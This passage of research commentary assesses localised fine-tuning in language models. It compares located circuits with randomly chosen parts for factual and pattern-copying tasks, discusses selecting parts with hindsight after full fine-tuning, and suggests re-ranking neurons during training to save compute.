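For biology, the located parts beat random ones by about 2 points on both measures, while the gaps for pattern copying were under 1 point. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to factual knowledge sitting mostly in feed-forward layers, which drift less, so an old location stays useful for longer. They suspect that this has made localisation look better than it is, since most studies of it deal with facts. The explanation is plausible, but one task of each kind is weak evidence for it.

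They also chose the parts with hindsight, by fine-tuning a whole model, locating the arithmetic circuit in the result, then going back to the original model and training only those parts. This worked clearly better than training the parts located before fine-tuning. It also changes what the search is for, because the parts that matter after training are partly those that were easiest to change, and they may not be where the ability was originally.

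Training a model twice to choose which parts to train takes a lot of compute. Researchers could use less by updating the selection during training, much as Pochinkov and Schoots rescore neurons after every pruning step. Mean absolute activation takes little enough compute to recalculate every few hundred steps. This would keep the ranking current, but researchers would still have to compare the result with training random neurons from the same layers.
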